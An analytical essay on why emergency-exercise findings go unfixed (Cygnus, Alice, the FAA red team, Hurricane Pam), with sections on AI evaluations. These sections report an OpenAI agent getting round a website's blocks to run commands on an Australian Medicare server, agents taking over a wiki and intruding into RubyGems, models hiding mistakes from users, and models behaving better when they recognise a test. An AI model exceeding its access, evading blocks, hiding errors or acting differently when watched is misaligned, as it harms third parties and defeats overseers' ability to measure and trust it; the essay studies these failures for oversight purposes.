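Japan's nuclear emergency drills before the 2011 Fukushima accident had a comparable gap. The independent commission that Japan's parliament set up to investigate the accident reported in 2012 that the government's annual drills had not considered a severe reactor accident, or a nuclear accident combined with another disaster. At Fukushima, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power needed to cool the reactors, and three of them melted down. The commission's criticism does not establish how tightly controllers directed participants, so the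 drills are better evidence that scenarios left out serious events than that controllers overruled participants.

### What a script is good for

Scripts are still useful, partly because they keep people safe. Kernan's live troops were making real parachute drops and assault landings, and commanders need to know in advance where everyone will be. A hospital practising how to evacuate its intensive care unit will use volunteers or dummies, and will decide beforehand which corridors must stay clear for real patients.

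A script also lets evaluators compare results. If two cities face the same flood at the same hour with the same official absent, a difference in their warning times is evidence of a difference between the cities. If the exercises unfold differently, the faster city may just have had an easier flood. Retests need a script too, because the official has to be absent again to show whether the city has fixed the problem.

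Scripting also helps an exercise cover its objectives. If Cygnus had started with the first infected traveller, its three days might have ended before the hospitals filled up, and participants would have learned less about social care or handling large numbers of deaths. Starting in week seven let the planners reach those problems, but it meant skipping everything that happens in weeks one to six.

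This was a sensible trade for a single exercise, but it did harm because no other exercise made up for it. Planners who want to know what a script has hidden should therefore check which parts of an emergency the whole programme of exercises has missed. They may need help to see these gaps. Boyd, Chambers and colleagues (2013), in *Emergency planning and management in health care*, note that disasters may occur when events contradict accepted assumptions, and people who write a scenario from the existing plan are likely to share its assumptions.

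Scripting does a different kind of harm when an organisation uses the outcome as evidence. The surrender of two islands let Blue's staff practise planning an assault on the other two, which was useful training but no evidence of whether Blue could have taken all four. Van Riper found it hard to see how the command could use any scripted event to assess its concepts, and his argument holds on that point even if every restriction had a good practical reason. A control team can limit the harm by recording each time it intervenes and what would probably have happened otherwise.

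### Tests of AI models

Many AI evaluations work like tightly scripted exercises. Testers give a model a fixed set of tasks, and a scorer, often a computer program, marks the results by a rule set in advance. Testers script evaluations for much the same reasons that planners script exercises. They can try dangerous requests in a simulated setting, put two models through identical tasks, and make sure they cover every ability on their list.

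AI tests can miss the same kinds of weakness. A model may do well on every task in a test and still behave badly in a situation that no task covers. Testers may also cap the number of steps a model can take, so a run that reaches the cap counts as a failure even if the model would have succeeded a few steps later. In a test of dangerous abilities, this makes the model look safer than it is.

A model that recognises a test is like a player in an exercise who knows what is coming. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They placed models in artificial situations designed to show whether a model would secretly break rules, and searched each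 model's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was being tested. The share of cases with such signs rose from 2% to 20.6% during training.

The 20.6% figure counts only what the model wrote in its reasoning, in situations the researchers had made up. It does not show that the model misbehaved in those cases or was faking good behaviour. The true share could be higher, because a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. More worrying for testers, the researchers found that models broke the rules less often when they believed they were in a test. The researchers had also trained models to break rules less, and could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

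For example, suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises one test in five, the testers will measure a rate of 8.4% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%). If a later version breaks the rule at the same two rates but recognises four tests in five, the measured rate falls to 3.6%, and the developer may report that the model has become safer. The rate in real use is still 10%, provided the model doesn't mistake real work for a test.

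The comparison with exercises has limits. People in an exercise almost always know that it is one, and evaluators can allow for that. People testing an AI model often do not know which tests it has recognised as tests, so they cannot easily adjust the results to account for this.

The limits also come about differently in exercises and AI evaluations. Exercise planners usually impose them on purpose, often to protect participants, and someone can be asked to justify them. Van Riper knew what the controllers had refused him and wrote a 21-page report about it. In an AI evaluation, a limit such as a missing tool or a short time allowance may be a by-product of how an engineer set up the software, and nobody may notice that it affected the result. If time runs out just before a model would have taken a dangerous step, the record shows only that the model did not take it. Testers would find out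 only if they suspected the time limit and reran the task with a longer one.

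## How does fear of embarrassment keep findings from those who could act?

After someone notices a fault, the news still has to reach a person who can fix it. People who fear embarrassment can hold that news back at several points, and each one's actions may look reasonable.

In the flood exercise, the planners might suspect that warnings will stall if the senior official is away. Because local reporters are coming to watch, they pick a day when she is in. Suppose she is called away and the warning is delayed anyway. The evaluator, who has to work with her next month, writes only that approval "could be streamlined". Her department worries that the city council will misread the report, so it sends the report only to its own senior staff. The lawyer who drafts the city's emergency rules would need only an afternoon to give her deputies the power to approve warnings, but he never hears of the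 problem. Although nobody has lied, the next flood warning will still be late if the official is away.

### Defensive routines and psychological safety

Chris Argyris, an organisational theorist at Harvard, called habits like these "defensive routines". In *Overcoming Organizational Defenses* (1990) he described them as actions or policies that spare people embarrassment or threat but also keep the organisation from finding out what causes the embarrassment or threat. A routine often starts with a mixed message, as when a director asks evaluators to be frank but not to alarm the mayor. The evaluators act as if they could do both, and nobody mentions the conflict or the fact that it is off limits. Such a routine is hard to break because a manager who asks why the report is so mild will embarrass everyone who helped soften it.

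Argyris drew mostly on his work with managers in particular organisations. In one method, a manager wrote a difficult conversation in one column and, beside it, what he had thought but not said. This is good evidence that people censor themselves, but it can't show how often they do so in exercises.

Amy Edmondson, also at Harvard, studied "psychological safety", a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared staff survey answers about teamwork and leadership with the number of medication errors detected in eight hospital units. She had expected fewer errors in the better-led units, but more were detected there. A researcher who did not know the error figures then visited the units and found that staff in some of them talked about mistakes much more openly. Edmondson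 concluded that the better-led units were probably reporting more of their errors, rather than making more. But eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors.

Her larger study, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams that felt safer were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss their errors, and teams that did this tended to perform better. The study can't fully separate cause from effect, since doing well may also make a team feel safe.

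The hospital result is a reason not to judge organisations by how many faults they report. Suppose two AI developers each have 50 incidents in a year in which a model exceeds its permissions. One reports 40 and the other reports 5. Anyone who only counted reports would think the second developer's models were safer.

However, Edmondson's surveys measured what happens inside a team. Team members can be frank with each other and still work for managers who don't pass their findings on.

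### Exercise Alice

Alice was the 2016 British exercise about a MERS outbreak. WSWS (2021), a socialist news site, quotes the law firm Leigh Day's summary of the results. The exercise identified 12 actions for Public Health England and four themes: quarantine versus self-isolation, levels of protective equipment, plans for taking samples in the community, and consistent messages to the public.

Several of these mattered to local councils, which went on to run contact tracing, testing and vaccination programmes during COVID-19, as openDemocracy notes. Mark Lloyd, who led the Local Government Association, which represents councils, told the Covid inquiry that nobody had informed them of Alice. The MJ, a local government magazine, also describes the association as "completely unaware" of the exercise. Councils took no part in it and never received the findings.

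If councils had seen the discussion of quarantine, they could have asked who would bring food to people confined to their homes. They might still not have prepared for this, since findings often go unfixed even when they reach the right people.

There is little evidence that anyone kept the Exercise Alice findings from councils in 2016 to avoid embarrassment. Public Health England perhaps pictured a large outbreak as one that hospitals and national agencies could handle by themselves, so the planners may not have thought of councils. Security is a less likely reason, because the report's themes contain nothing obviously dangerous and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry now has the *Exercise Alice Report* (2016) on its website.

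Concern about reputation appears in the record, but in 2021, five years later. WSWS quotes an argument against releasing the report on the grounds that people might misinterpret it and lose confidence in the government's and health service's response to COVID-19. An official could have made this argument in good faith, because people who distrust the authorities may be less willing to isolate or be vaccinated. The argument was about what the public should see at a time when it was too late for councils to prepare. The government also released its report on Exercise Cygnus only after legal action. This is evidence of reluctance to publish, but it doesn't explain why councils had not received the findings years earlier.

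### The airport red team

Investigators properly examined motive in an American case from the same period as Millennium Challenge. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team of four to eight agents who tried to smuggle simulated weapons and explosives through airports. One of them, Bogdan Dzakovic, complained after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that managers had suppressed the team's results to protect the airlines.

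After the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) investigated, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, questioned the investigators about points that Dzakovic disputed.

| Dzakovic's allegation | What the investigators concluded |
|---|---|
| Managers suppressed the team's results | No evidence. The team reported in writing on every trip, and headquarters sent summaries to field offices |
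| Managers told the team not to return to airports that did badly | No evidence. Follow-up was not the team's job, although it tested San Juan in 1998 and went back in each of the next three years |
| His manager told him to leave an airline's damaging remark out of the San Juan report | Unproven. The report did not contain the remark, but the manager denied giving the order and the agent who supposedly heard the remark did not recall it |
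| The team had to contact local officials before testing explosives detectors | True, but the manager's reason was plausible, since the machines were often out of service. Failure rates rose slightly afterwards |
| An official had him drop data that made a screening program look bad | Unproven because testimony conflicted, although the study had other flaws |
| The FAA failed to use the findings to improve security | True. The red team found high failure rates throughout its existence, with no sustained improvement |

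The investigators traced the failure to how the FAA handled the findings. Headquarters wrote to airlines about the faults but usually did not send copies to the field offices that supervised those airlines, and it did not track whether anyone had fixed them. The FAA also considered the red team's results unsuitable as grounds for fines because they did not come from standard tests. In those tests, which field offices had to use in fairness to the airlines, the simulated bomb was clearly visible in an uncluttered bag. The red team made its tests more realistic by hiding its bombs among other objects, as a terrorist might.

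Tests at Frankfurt in 1996 show how neglect can look like a cover-up. Screeners missed the simulated bombs in all of the first 13 suitcases. The team paused to let the airlines improve, came back a few months later, and got another 18 past them. The FAA then ended the project, though it had planned 60 tests, and Dzakovic saw no sign that anyone had acted on the results. But the investigators told the Office of Special Counsel that FAA managers had expected poor results and had ordered the tests to persuade Congress to pay for better detectors. A regional manager had also used X-ray images of the missed bags to train screeners, but nobody had told the red team.

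The investigation had weaknesses. Several conclusions relied partly on denials by the managers Dzakovic had accused. He offered a witness to say that managers had ordered advance notice for other kinds of test, but the witness withdrew for fear of retaliation. Failures rose slightly after the notices began, but this is not decisive, because many agents ignored the instruction and, according to Dzakovic, the team had started using test objects that were harder to spot.

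The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over airport security, promised to track recommendations and give screeners immediate feedback. When asked whom it had held accountable, the agency replied that no former member of the red team would work on covert testing. The Office of Special Counsel called this response unreasonable, because the investigators had blamed the team's superiors. A tester elsewhere in government could easily have concluded that reporting a scandal would hurt his career, though the TSA may only have wanted a fresh start.

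The Office of Special Counsel said "the result was the same" whether officials had suppressed the findings or neglected them. The danger to passengers was the same, but suppression and neglect need different remedies. A tracking system helps when reports get lost, but an official who wants to hide a report can leave it out of the system.

### Telling embarrassment from secrecy and neglect

Organisations sometimes have good reasons to keep findings confidential. A detailed account of how to get a bomb past a scanner would help terrorists. A company that has harmed someone may face a lawsuit or prosecution, so its lawyers will want to check the facts before anyone describes them. Privacy can also make a debrief more honest, since a nurse may admit a mistake to her colleagues that she would not admit in front of a reporter. The evaluators can keep her name private and still tell the hospital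 what needs fixing.

When a finding is restricted for security reasons, the people who have to fix the problem should still be able to see it. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, TSA leaders in 2026 had no access to a key finding from a test of their own airport checkpoints. Auditors from the TSA's parent department had sent in a red team, and they questioned whether scanners could detect threats in footwear well enough to support a popular 2025 policy of letting passengers keep their shoes on. The department classified the finding as Top Secret and allowed 13 people to see it. The auditors asked repeatedly for the restriction to be lifted, without success. The head of the department told lawmakers that it had carried out all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the department's inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this.

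The need to keep details from terrorists could justify a short list of readers, but it hardly justifies leaving out the agency responsible for the repair. It is unclear whether officials were protecting a popular policy or had drawn up a careless list and then ignored their mail. Investigators can rarely prove motive in such cases, because people seldom write down that they are hiding something to avoid embarrassment, and they usually give security or accuracy as the reason instead.

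Comparing how an organisation handles good and bad news can help distinguish fear of embarrassment from neglect. Suppose an agency sends 90% of its favourable exercise reports to outside partners within a month, but only 40% of its unfavourable ones. Neglect alone would not explain the gap, because a careless office should fail to send both kinds at about the same rate. If the agency sent only 40% of both, neglect would be the better explanation. Even a large gap would not prove that embarrassment was the cause, since unfavourable reports may contain more sensitive details or take longer to check. The FAA's investigators made a similar comparison when they searched the red team's statistics for kinds of test that managers had dropped after bad results, and they found no such pattern.

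Successive drafts of a report can also show who softened a finding and when. If an evaluator wrote that the warnings were two hours late and a manager changed this to "some delay", an investigator can ask the manager why. A restriction that stays in place after its stated reason no longer applies is also evidence. Once an airport has replaced its scanners, for example, it has much less need to hide what the old ones missed.

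### An unpublished American study of AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) completed a red-teaming study of AI systems in 2024 and did not publish it. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises reporting by WIRED in 2025. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST had withheld the findings to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and its parent department declined to comment.

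If this account is right, officials feared a political reaction more than they feared looking incompetent. Argyris's definition covers both, since it includes threat as well as embarrassment. A former NIST employee said that publishing similar studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, so the change of government cannot be the whole explanation. The Trump administration's own AI plan, released in July 2025, called for the kind of red-teaming the study had done. But it also directed NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its AI risk guidance, so the officials' worry may have had some basis.

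The harm from withholding the study is hard to judge. Developers whose systems the red team tested may have learned about their weaknesses directly, but other developers could not check whether they had the same ones. Some related work was published, though it does not replace the official findings. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), for example, proposes a model for public red-teaming and thanks colleagues at NIST and a red team from CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security.

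Washington has since kept some of its testing rules private as well. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee AI so that people can see and question the rules. Hiding exact test questions can be justified, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but it is harder to justify hiding the standard a model has to meet, because a developer needs to know it to comply.

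### Telling Australia about the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to run its own commands on the server and read parts of the program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

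Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the break-in on 18 June to OpenAI's email of 10 September. But TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach only on 11 August, while searching old records for misbehaviour by its models. Fear of embarrassment could therefore explain only the last 30 days or so, when OpenAI knew about the breach and the Australian government did not. That delay mattered because the hole in the website was still there, and someone else might have used it.

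OpenAI attributed those 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This is plausible, because the company was reviewing billions of runs. Legal caution could also have played a part, since the government later asked whether anyone had committed a crime. The email was fairly candid, describing what the agent had done and offering a briefing with evidence. But OpenAI sent it to an address where members of the public report security problems, a strange choice for telling a government that OpenAI's own software had broken into its website. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that the company's protocols were not good enough. That points toward neglect rather than concealment, although Altman also had a reason to prefer that explanation, because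 neglect is less embarrassing to admit.

The Australian government also had delays. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs them from almost 100 pages of emails and texts released to parliament. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email. The released documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

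OpenAI's internal records from those 30 days would help to explain the delay. If engineers were still working out in early September what the agent had done, checking the facts explains most of the delay. If they had finished by 20 August and OpenAI spent the remaining three weeks deciding what to say, fear of embarrassment or legal trouble becomes more likely. Comparing the delay with the time OpenAI took to notify organisations about less serious incidents would also help.

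### Were the 2026 incident reports voluntary?

Developers also published damaging information about their own models in 2026, which seems to count against the idea that they hide whatever embarrasses them. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presented six reports of misbehaviour, including cases in which models had hidden mistakes from users, and a new policy for disclosing misbehaviour. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes the six as previously unreported, so OpenAI was not just confirming outsiders' findings.

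Outside discoveries probably did influence the timing. Early that month, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, and said it would develop criteria for reporting such cases. It had acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties made them public. SiliconANGLE reports OpenAI's explanation that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misbehaviour that falls short of a security incident. That gap was real, but a company can disclose such misbehaviour without a standard.

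OpenAI was slow to publish the six reports. It published one case 38 days after finding it, another after 69 days, and at least two after 114, according to the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The new policy allows OpenAI to publish before it has fixed the problem, which should shorten the wait. The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. The policy puts cases that affect third parties on a slower track for good reason, because publishing an unrepaired weakness makes it easier for others to exploit. But these cases are also likely to be the most embarrassing, so a delay could be due to reluctance as easily as caution.

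The contents of the reports therefore look voluntary, but their timing looks at least partly forced. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, so OpenAI is not unusual in being late. OpenAI has said that its six cases are not a complete account and do not show how often models misbehave. Its own safety staff decide which cases to investigate.

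Outsiders could estimate what share of incidents a developer leaves unpublished by checking the ones they find themselves against those it has published. If journalists and security researchers independently found 10 incidents that the developer already knew about, and it had published 8 of them beforehand, that would suggest it discloses roughly 80% of the incidents outsiders can detect. With only 10 incidents the estimate would be rough, and it would not cover misbehaviour that never leaves the developer's own computers.

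## Who is supposed to fix what an exercise finds?

The people who run an exercise can rarely fix the problems they find. In the flood example, the evaluators might work for the city's emergency planning office. The legal department controls the rule on who may approve warnings, the senior official's department would have to train her deputies, and the finance department holds the money for training. The evaluators can't order any of them to act, so they write that "approval arrangements should be reviewed", which everyone can agree with because no one in particular has to do anything about it.

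The vague wording also spares the evaluators some trouble. If they wrote that the city's lawyer must change the rule by March, he could object that they had no right to give him work, and they might have named the wrong person. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), on the British influenza exercise of October 2016, contains a real example. The agency's medical director wrote in the introduction, "It is suggested that the lessons identified are reviewed by the appropriate organisations", and added that the lessons were not necessarily the agency's position. Players had come from 13 government departments, the health service, prisons and the devolved governments, and Public Health England could not instruct most of them. The wording reflected the agency's limited authority, but it let each organisation decide that a lesson applied to somebody else.

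Other exercise reports have the same weakness, including most of the European ones that Utheim and colleagues studied. Campaigners pressed for the release of other British pandemic exercise reports, and they complain in Cygnus Reports' *Seven reports* that most state lessons without detail and rarely tie those lessons to specific objectives.

Irons (2006) argues in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise* that large organisations make the problem worse. As an organisation grows more complex, its experts tend to work in separate units, which splits up both information and responsibility. Staff who notice a problem can then leave it to another unit, which has little reason to take it on because prevention costs money now and brings no immediate benefit.

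### The readiness board

Exercise Cygnus had a more formal follow-up than most exercises. It produced four main conclusions and 22 detailed lessons. One conclusion was that Britain's plans, policies and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. The lessons included a shortage of extra capacity in hospitals and social care, and uncertainty about how much support social care would have to give if hospitals freed beds by moving patients into it.

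According to Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a sub-committee of ministers and officials then met in February 2017 to discuss pandemic influenza, which the prime minister, Theresa May, called the greatest risk the country faced. They raised three issues that would matter a great deal in 2020: whether to encourage people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, what different kinds of pandemic might look like, and what more radical measures might slow a virus. But the record of the meeting does not mention the conclusion that Britain's plans were insufficient.

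In March 2017, at the sub-committee's request, the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, with co-chairs from the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health. Its April work plan covered hospital care, social care, deaths, staff absence, a draft emergency law, public communications and work with local services. It left out all three issues from February. Hallett calls these important omissions, and there seems to have been nobody to pursue them. Adding them to the plan might not have been enough, because the board left much of the planned work unfinished.

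The board was short of staff from the start. Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that coordinates emergency planning. In August 2017 she warned the national security adviser that "there remains a lack of resource committed to the programme", and identified pressure on the Department of Health as the main risk. The board was due to finish everything by early 2018. In April 2018 the two responsible ministers, Jeremy Hunt and David Lidington, wrote to colleagues that a lot had been done but more remained, and promised another update in early 2019.

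Their letter went to the members of a sub-committee that had met for the last time in February 2017. The readiness board reported to this sub-committee through the two ministers. The board itself did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Its members then agreed they needed to "re-invigorate" it, and next met on 23 January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading in China.

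Matt Hancock, who replaced Hunt as health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that he found these arrangements "reassuring", because "there was a structure, a resourced structure to make it happen". Yet Hammond had warned about the lack of resources 11 months before Hancock took office. During Hancock's first 16 months, the board went a year without meeting.

A committee can easily be mistaken for an owner because it has a name, chairs and a work plan. A minister who asks whether anyone is dealing with pandemic flu will be told that a board is. Hancock would have learned more by asking how many of the 22 lessons the board had dealt with and who was working on the rest. But a new minister inherits hundreds of such programmes, and Hallett accepts that ministers cannot follow up every report. The board's two chairs were closer to the work, but they worked in different departments, and neither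 could make the other's department supply more people.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published a progress table from June 2020 that lists eight lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress. Hallett's total of 14 incomplete lessons combines the last two groups. The government had already developed new plans or policies for six of the 14, so it would be unfair to say that it had ignored them all.

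The table also has a column for owners, and the first entry names the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. By 2020, at least, someone had written down who was responsible, which complicates the idea that nobody owned the lessons. The table's compilers noted that the lessons and the projects in the government's programme "do not match one-for-one", so the board could have finished every project on its list and still left some lessons unaddressed.

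### Competing priorities and lost memory

Much of the staff time went to Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In November 2018 Hammond told the readiness board that this work had grown and would keep growing. The chair reminded members that prioritising it should not mean giving other work less priority, but without extra people they could hardly avoid doing so. By January 2019 the secretariat had paused everything except no-deal preparation and a few essential activities. According to a government briefing of May 2020, also published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials had still not updated the public pandemic flu strategy of 2011 or produced a checklist for businesses, though they had made progress on the work behind both.

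The other governments in the UK had similar trouble. Northern Ireland paused its work on extra health and social care capacity throughout 2019, and an internal email that November described its emergency planning branch as "not fit for purpose" after years of underinvestment. Wales appears to have put off its own work until the UK board updated the 2011 strategy, but that update stalled. Scotland's board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019, but Scotland had only 8 of the 22 lessons incomplete when the pandemic arrived. This looks better than the UK's 14, but different people did the two counts at different times and may have defined "complete" differently.

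These choices have a reasonable defence. Emma Reed, a senior health official, told the inquiry that leaving the EU without a deal was a very real and credible threat at the time, according to a summary by NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts. That threat had a date, while a pandemic might not come for decades. Officials would have struggled to justify letting medicines run out at the ports because they were updating a flu strategy.

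The no-deal work also had benefits. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, said it had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19 because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could move to the pandemic response. Michael Gove, another minister, agreed. The inquiry heard that the government had also gained larger stockpiles of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. Dowden and Gove had an interest in defending a policy they had helped to carry out, but the extra staff and stockpiles are concrete gains. The readiness board had also finished some of its own work, including a draft pandemic bill and part of the planning for large numbers of deaths.

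None of this gave social care the extra capacity that Cygnus had shown it would need. The no-deal work can explain only part of the delay, because the board was already short of staff in August 2017 and missed its deadline in early 2018, before the secretariat paused its other projects. Hallett concluded that the board would not have finished on time even without Operation Yellowhammer.

A senior official also told the inquiry that since 2009 the Cabinet Office had reordered its priorities for at least 32 emergencies, or more than two a year. If a small team prepares for future emergencies only when there is no current one, it will rarely finish the work. Work on a lesson from Exercise Alice, the MERS exercise held eight months before Cygnus, also went unfinished. Health officials had started to study how East Asian countries used quarantine, but they put the study on hold in what they called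 a "workload prioritisation exercise", and it was still on hold in 2020.

Staff turnover makes a pause more dangerous, because different people may resume the work. By the time COVID-19 reached Britain, both ministers who had signed the April 2018 letter had changed jobs or left government. Players in Cygnus had relied on what they remembered of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans, which works only while enough people who were there in 2009 remain. Hallett names the loss of institutional memory as one cause of inaction and recommends a single online archive of exercise reports and action plans. An archive would help a new official find out what Cygnus had shown about social care, but the official would still need people and money to act on it.

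### Hurricane Pam

An American exercise shows how a small shortage of money can delay a large project. In September 1998 a hurricane turned away from New Orleans at the last moment, and emergency planners realised how badly prepared the city was. In August 2000 Louisiana asked FEMA to pay for a plan, but FEMA did not respond at the time. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina, describes the years of delay that followed. A contractor began gathering information in late 2001, but budget problems, a dispute over the scope of the work and the transfer of FEMA staff to homeland security slowed the project.

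When money finally came through in March 2004, officials had to spend it by the end of September. Planners normally write a plan and then test it in an exercise, but these officials had so little time that they used an exercise to write the plan. They proposed 14 topics, but FEMA found this too expensive, so the state dropped six, including evacuation before the storm. FEMA witnesses said that other studies and plans already covered evacuation. But one of those studies had estimated in 2002 that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport of their own.

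More than 300 people took part in the exercise from 16 to 23 July 2004. In the scenario, a slow hurricane called Pam flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. The participants produced a 120-page draft plan within weeks and expected to fill its gaps in later workshops. They had to postpone the first workshop, set for September, because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of the more than $1.5 million it had committed to the project by August 2005. FEMA officials blamed "DHS taxes", their name for money that the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took from their budget.

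The workshop on transport finally took place in late July 2005. Participants judged that planning for buses and passengers was "less than 10% done". New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. Participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a hurricane hit, but no level of government arranged this. The contractor rushed a draft transport plan to FEMA on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck.

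*A Failure of Initiative*, the report of a separate investigation by the U.S. House of Representatives, gives different dates for the follow-up workshops, November 2004 and August 2005. The Senate's dates are probably more reliable because they come from the contractor's own records. Senate and House investigators both found that the work was incomplete, partly because of a shortage of money. House investigators also found that officials had planned a second Pam exercise for the summer of 2005 and cancelled it, apparently for lack of funds.

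Nobody can know how much the $15,000 would have changed. A transport workshop in September 2004 would have given officials eleven months to find drivers instead of one, but they might have left the job undone anyway. *Hurricane Katrina*, the full Senate report, found that Louisiana should have given more thought to filling the gaps in federal funding itself. The state had asked for the plan and had the most to lose, yet it treated the project as something for the federal government to pay for.

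Officials also disagreed about what they had agreed to do. Walter Maestri, the emergency director of Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, saw the Pam documents as a kind of contract. He expected FEMA to arrive with food, water and ice within two or three days of the storm, but said substantial help took 11 days. Madhu Beriwal, who ran the contractor, saw the plan as a guide that state and local officials had to turn into their own detailed plans. Scott Wells, a FEMA official, listed six areas where the state should have developed its plans further, and thought it had made progress on only one, medical evacuation.

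All three had reasons to shift blame, so their accounts do not settle who was right. But their disagreement is evidence that the plan was unclear about who should do what, since each of them could read it and conclude that someone else had the next task.

Pam was still worth holding. The state used its lessons to improve a scheme for turning incoming motorway lanes into outgoing ones, and more than 1.2 million people left in the two days before Katrina. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' record of a hearing on the exercise, reports that the National Guard used Pam's lessons on distributing food and water. Rescue teams also followed Pam's plan of carrying people by boat or helicopter to dry ground, which was the part of the plan they controlled. The next part needed buses, but in some places nobody had arranged onward transport,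 food or water, and people waited there for days.

### No owner, too many owners, or no money

In both countries, the follow-up failed in more than one way. It is worth keeping these failures apart because they need different remedies.

| What is missing | In the flood example | In a real case | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner | The report recommends a "review" and names nobody | The readiness board's work plan left out three issues raised in February 2017 | Someone senior assigns the task to a person |
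| Agreement among several owners | The legal department and the official's department each expect the other to change the rule | Parish, state and FEMA officials disagreed about who had to act on the Pam plan | One body gets the final say, and the others agree in writing what they will supply |
| Money or staff | The lawyer has the task but no time for it | FEMA could not pay $15,000 for travel | The organisation provides the resources or openly accepts the risk |

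Britain's border controls are a good example of a problem that too many organisations were responsible for fixing. In 2017 Public Health England reviewed health services at ports, where it shared responsibility with the border police, local councils, the health service and the animal health agency. It found no document explaining how they should work together. A later head of its successor agency told the inquiry that screening travellers was one of the problems Public Health England could not solve alone, because it needed help from "almost everybody" in government. Public Health England did write a description of each body's role, and in November 2019 the health department agreed to a programme of emergency plans, exercises and quarantine facilities at ports, but the programme was unfinished when COVID-19 arrived.

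FEMA had the opposite problem. It had a clear duty to prepare for disasters but lacked the means. Its director, Michael Brown, said he had told officials several times before Katrina that the agency was not getting the money or people it needed. He was defending his own record, but the travel money is independent evidence that FEMA was short of funds. An appendix to *Hurricane Katrina* holds the president, as head of the federal government, responsible for this lack of resources.

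An organisation that mistakes one failure for another can put much effort into the wrong remedy. Naming a lead official would not have paid for the Pam workshops, and more money for buses would not have settled whether the city, the state or FEMA should hire the drivers. Organisations often respond to all three failures by setting up a committee, because it costs little and appears to give the problem an owner, but a committee only helps if its members can assign work and supply staff. Hallett found that the British system had created processes for solving problems instead of solving them.

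Sometimes a finding goes unfixed because the recommendation is impractical. *Mind the gap*, a study comparing the Cygnus recommendations with Britain's response to COVID-19, argues that organisations can only adopt recommendations that are feasible in their own setting. For example, almost no one below the finance minister could carry out a recommendation to "expand social care capacity". If the recommendation were for each council to list the care homes able to take hospital patients at short notice, the task would be much smaller, but a council official could do it. Infeasibility doesn't explain every unfixed finding, since hiring bus drivers was feasible. Still, the study's argument suggests that evaluators should consider who could do a task before they recommend it.

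### Who acts on an AI test result

An AI developer's safety framework can specify, before testing begins, who will decide what to do about the findings. Few exercise reports name a decision-maker. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each revised their frameworks more than once, so who decides depends on the version.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the chief executive or someone he designated made the final decision, and a board committee oversaw these decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included making sure the work had enough resources. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left approval of a response plan to suitable governance bodies within the company and named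 three internal councils only as examples, so an outsider could not tell which of them would have to act.

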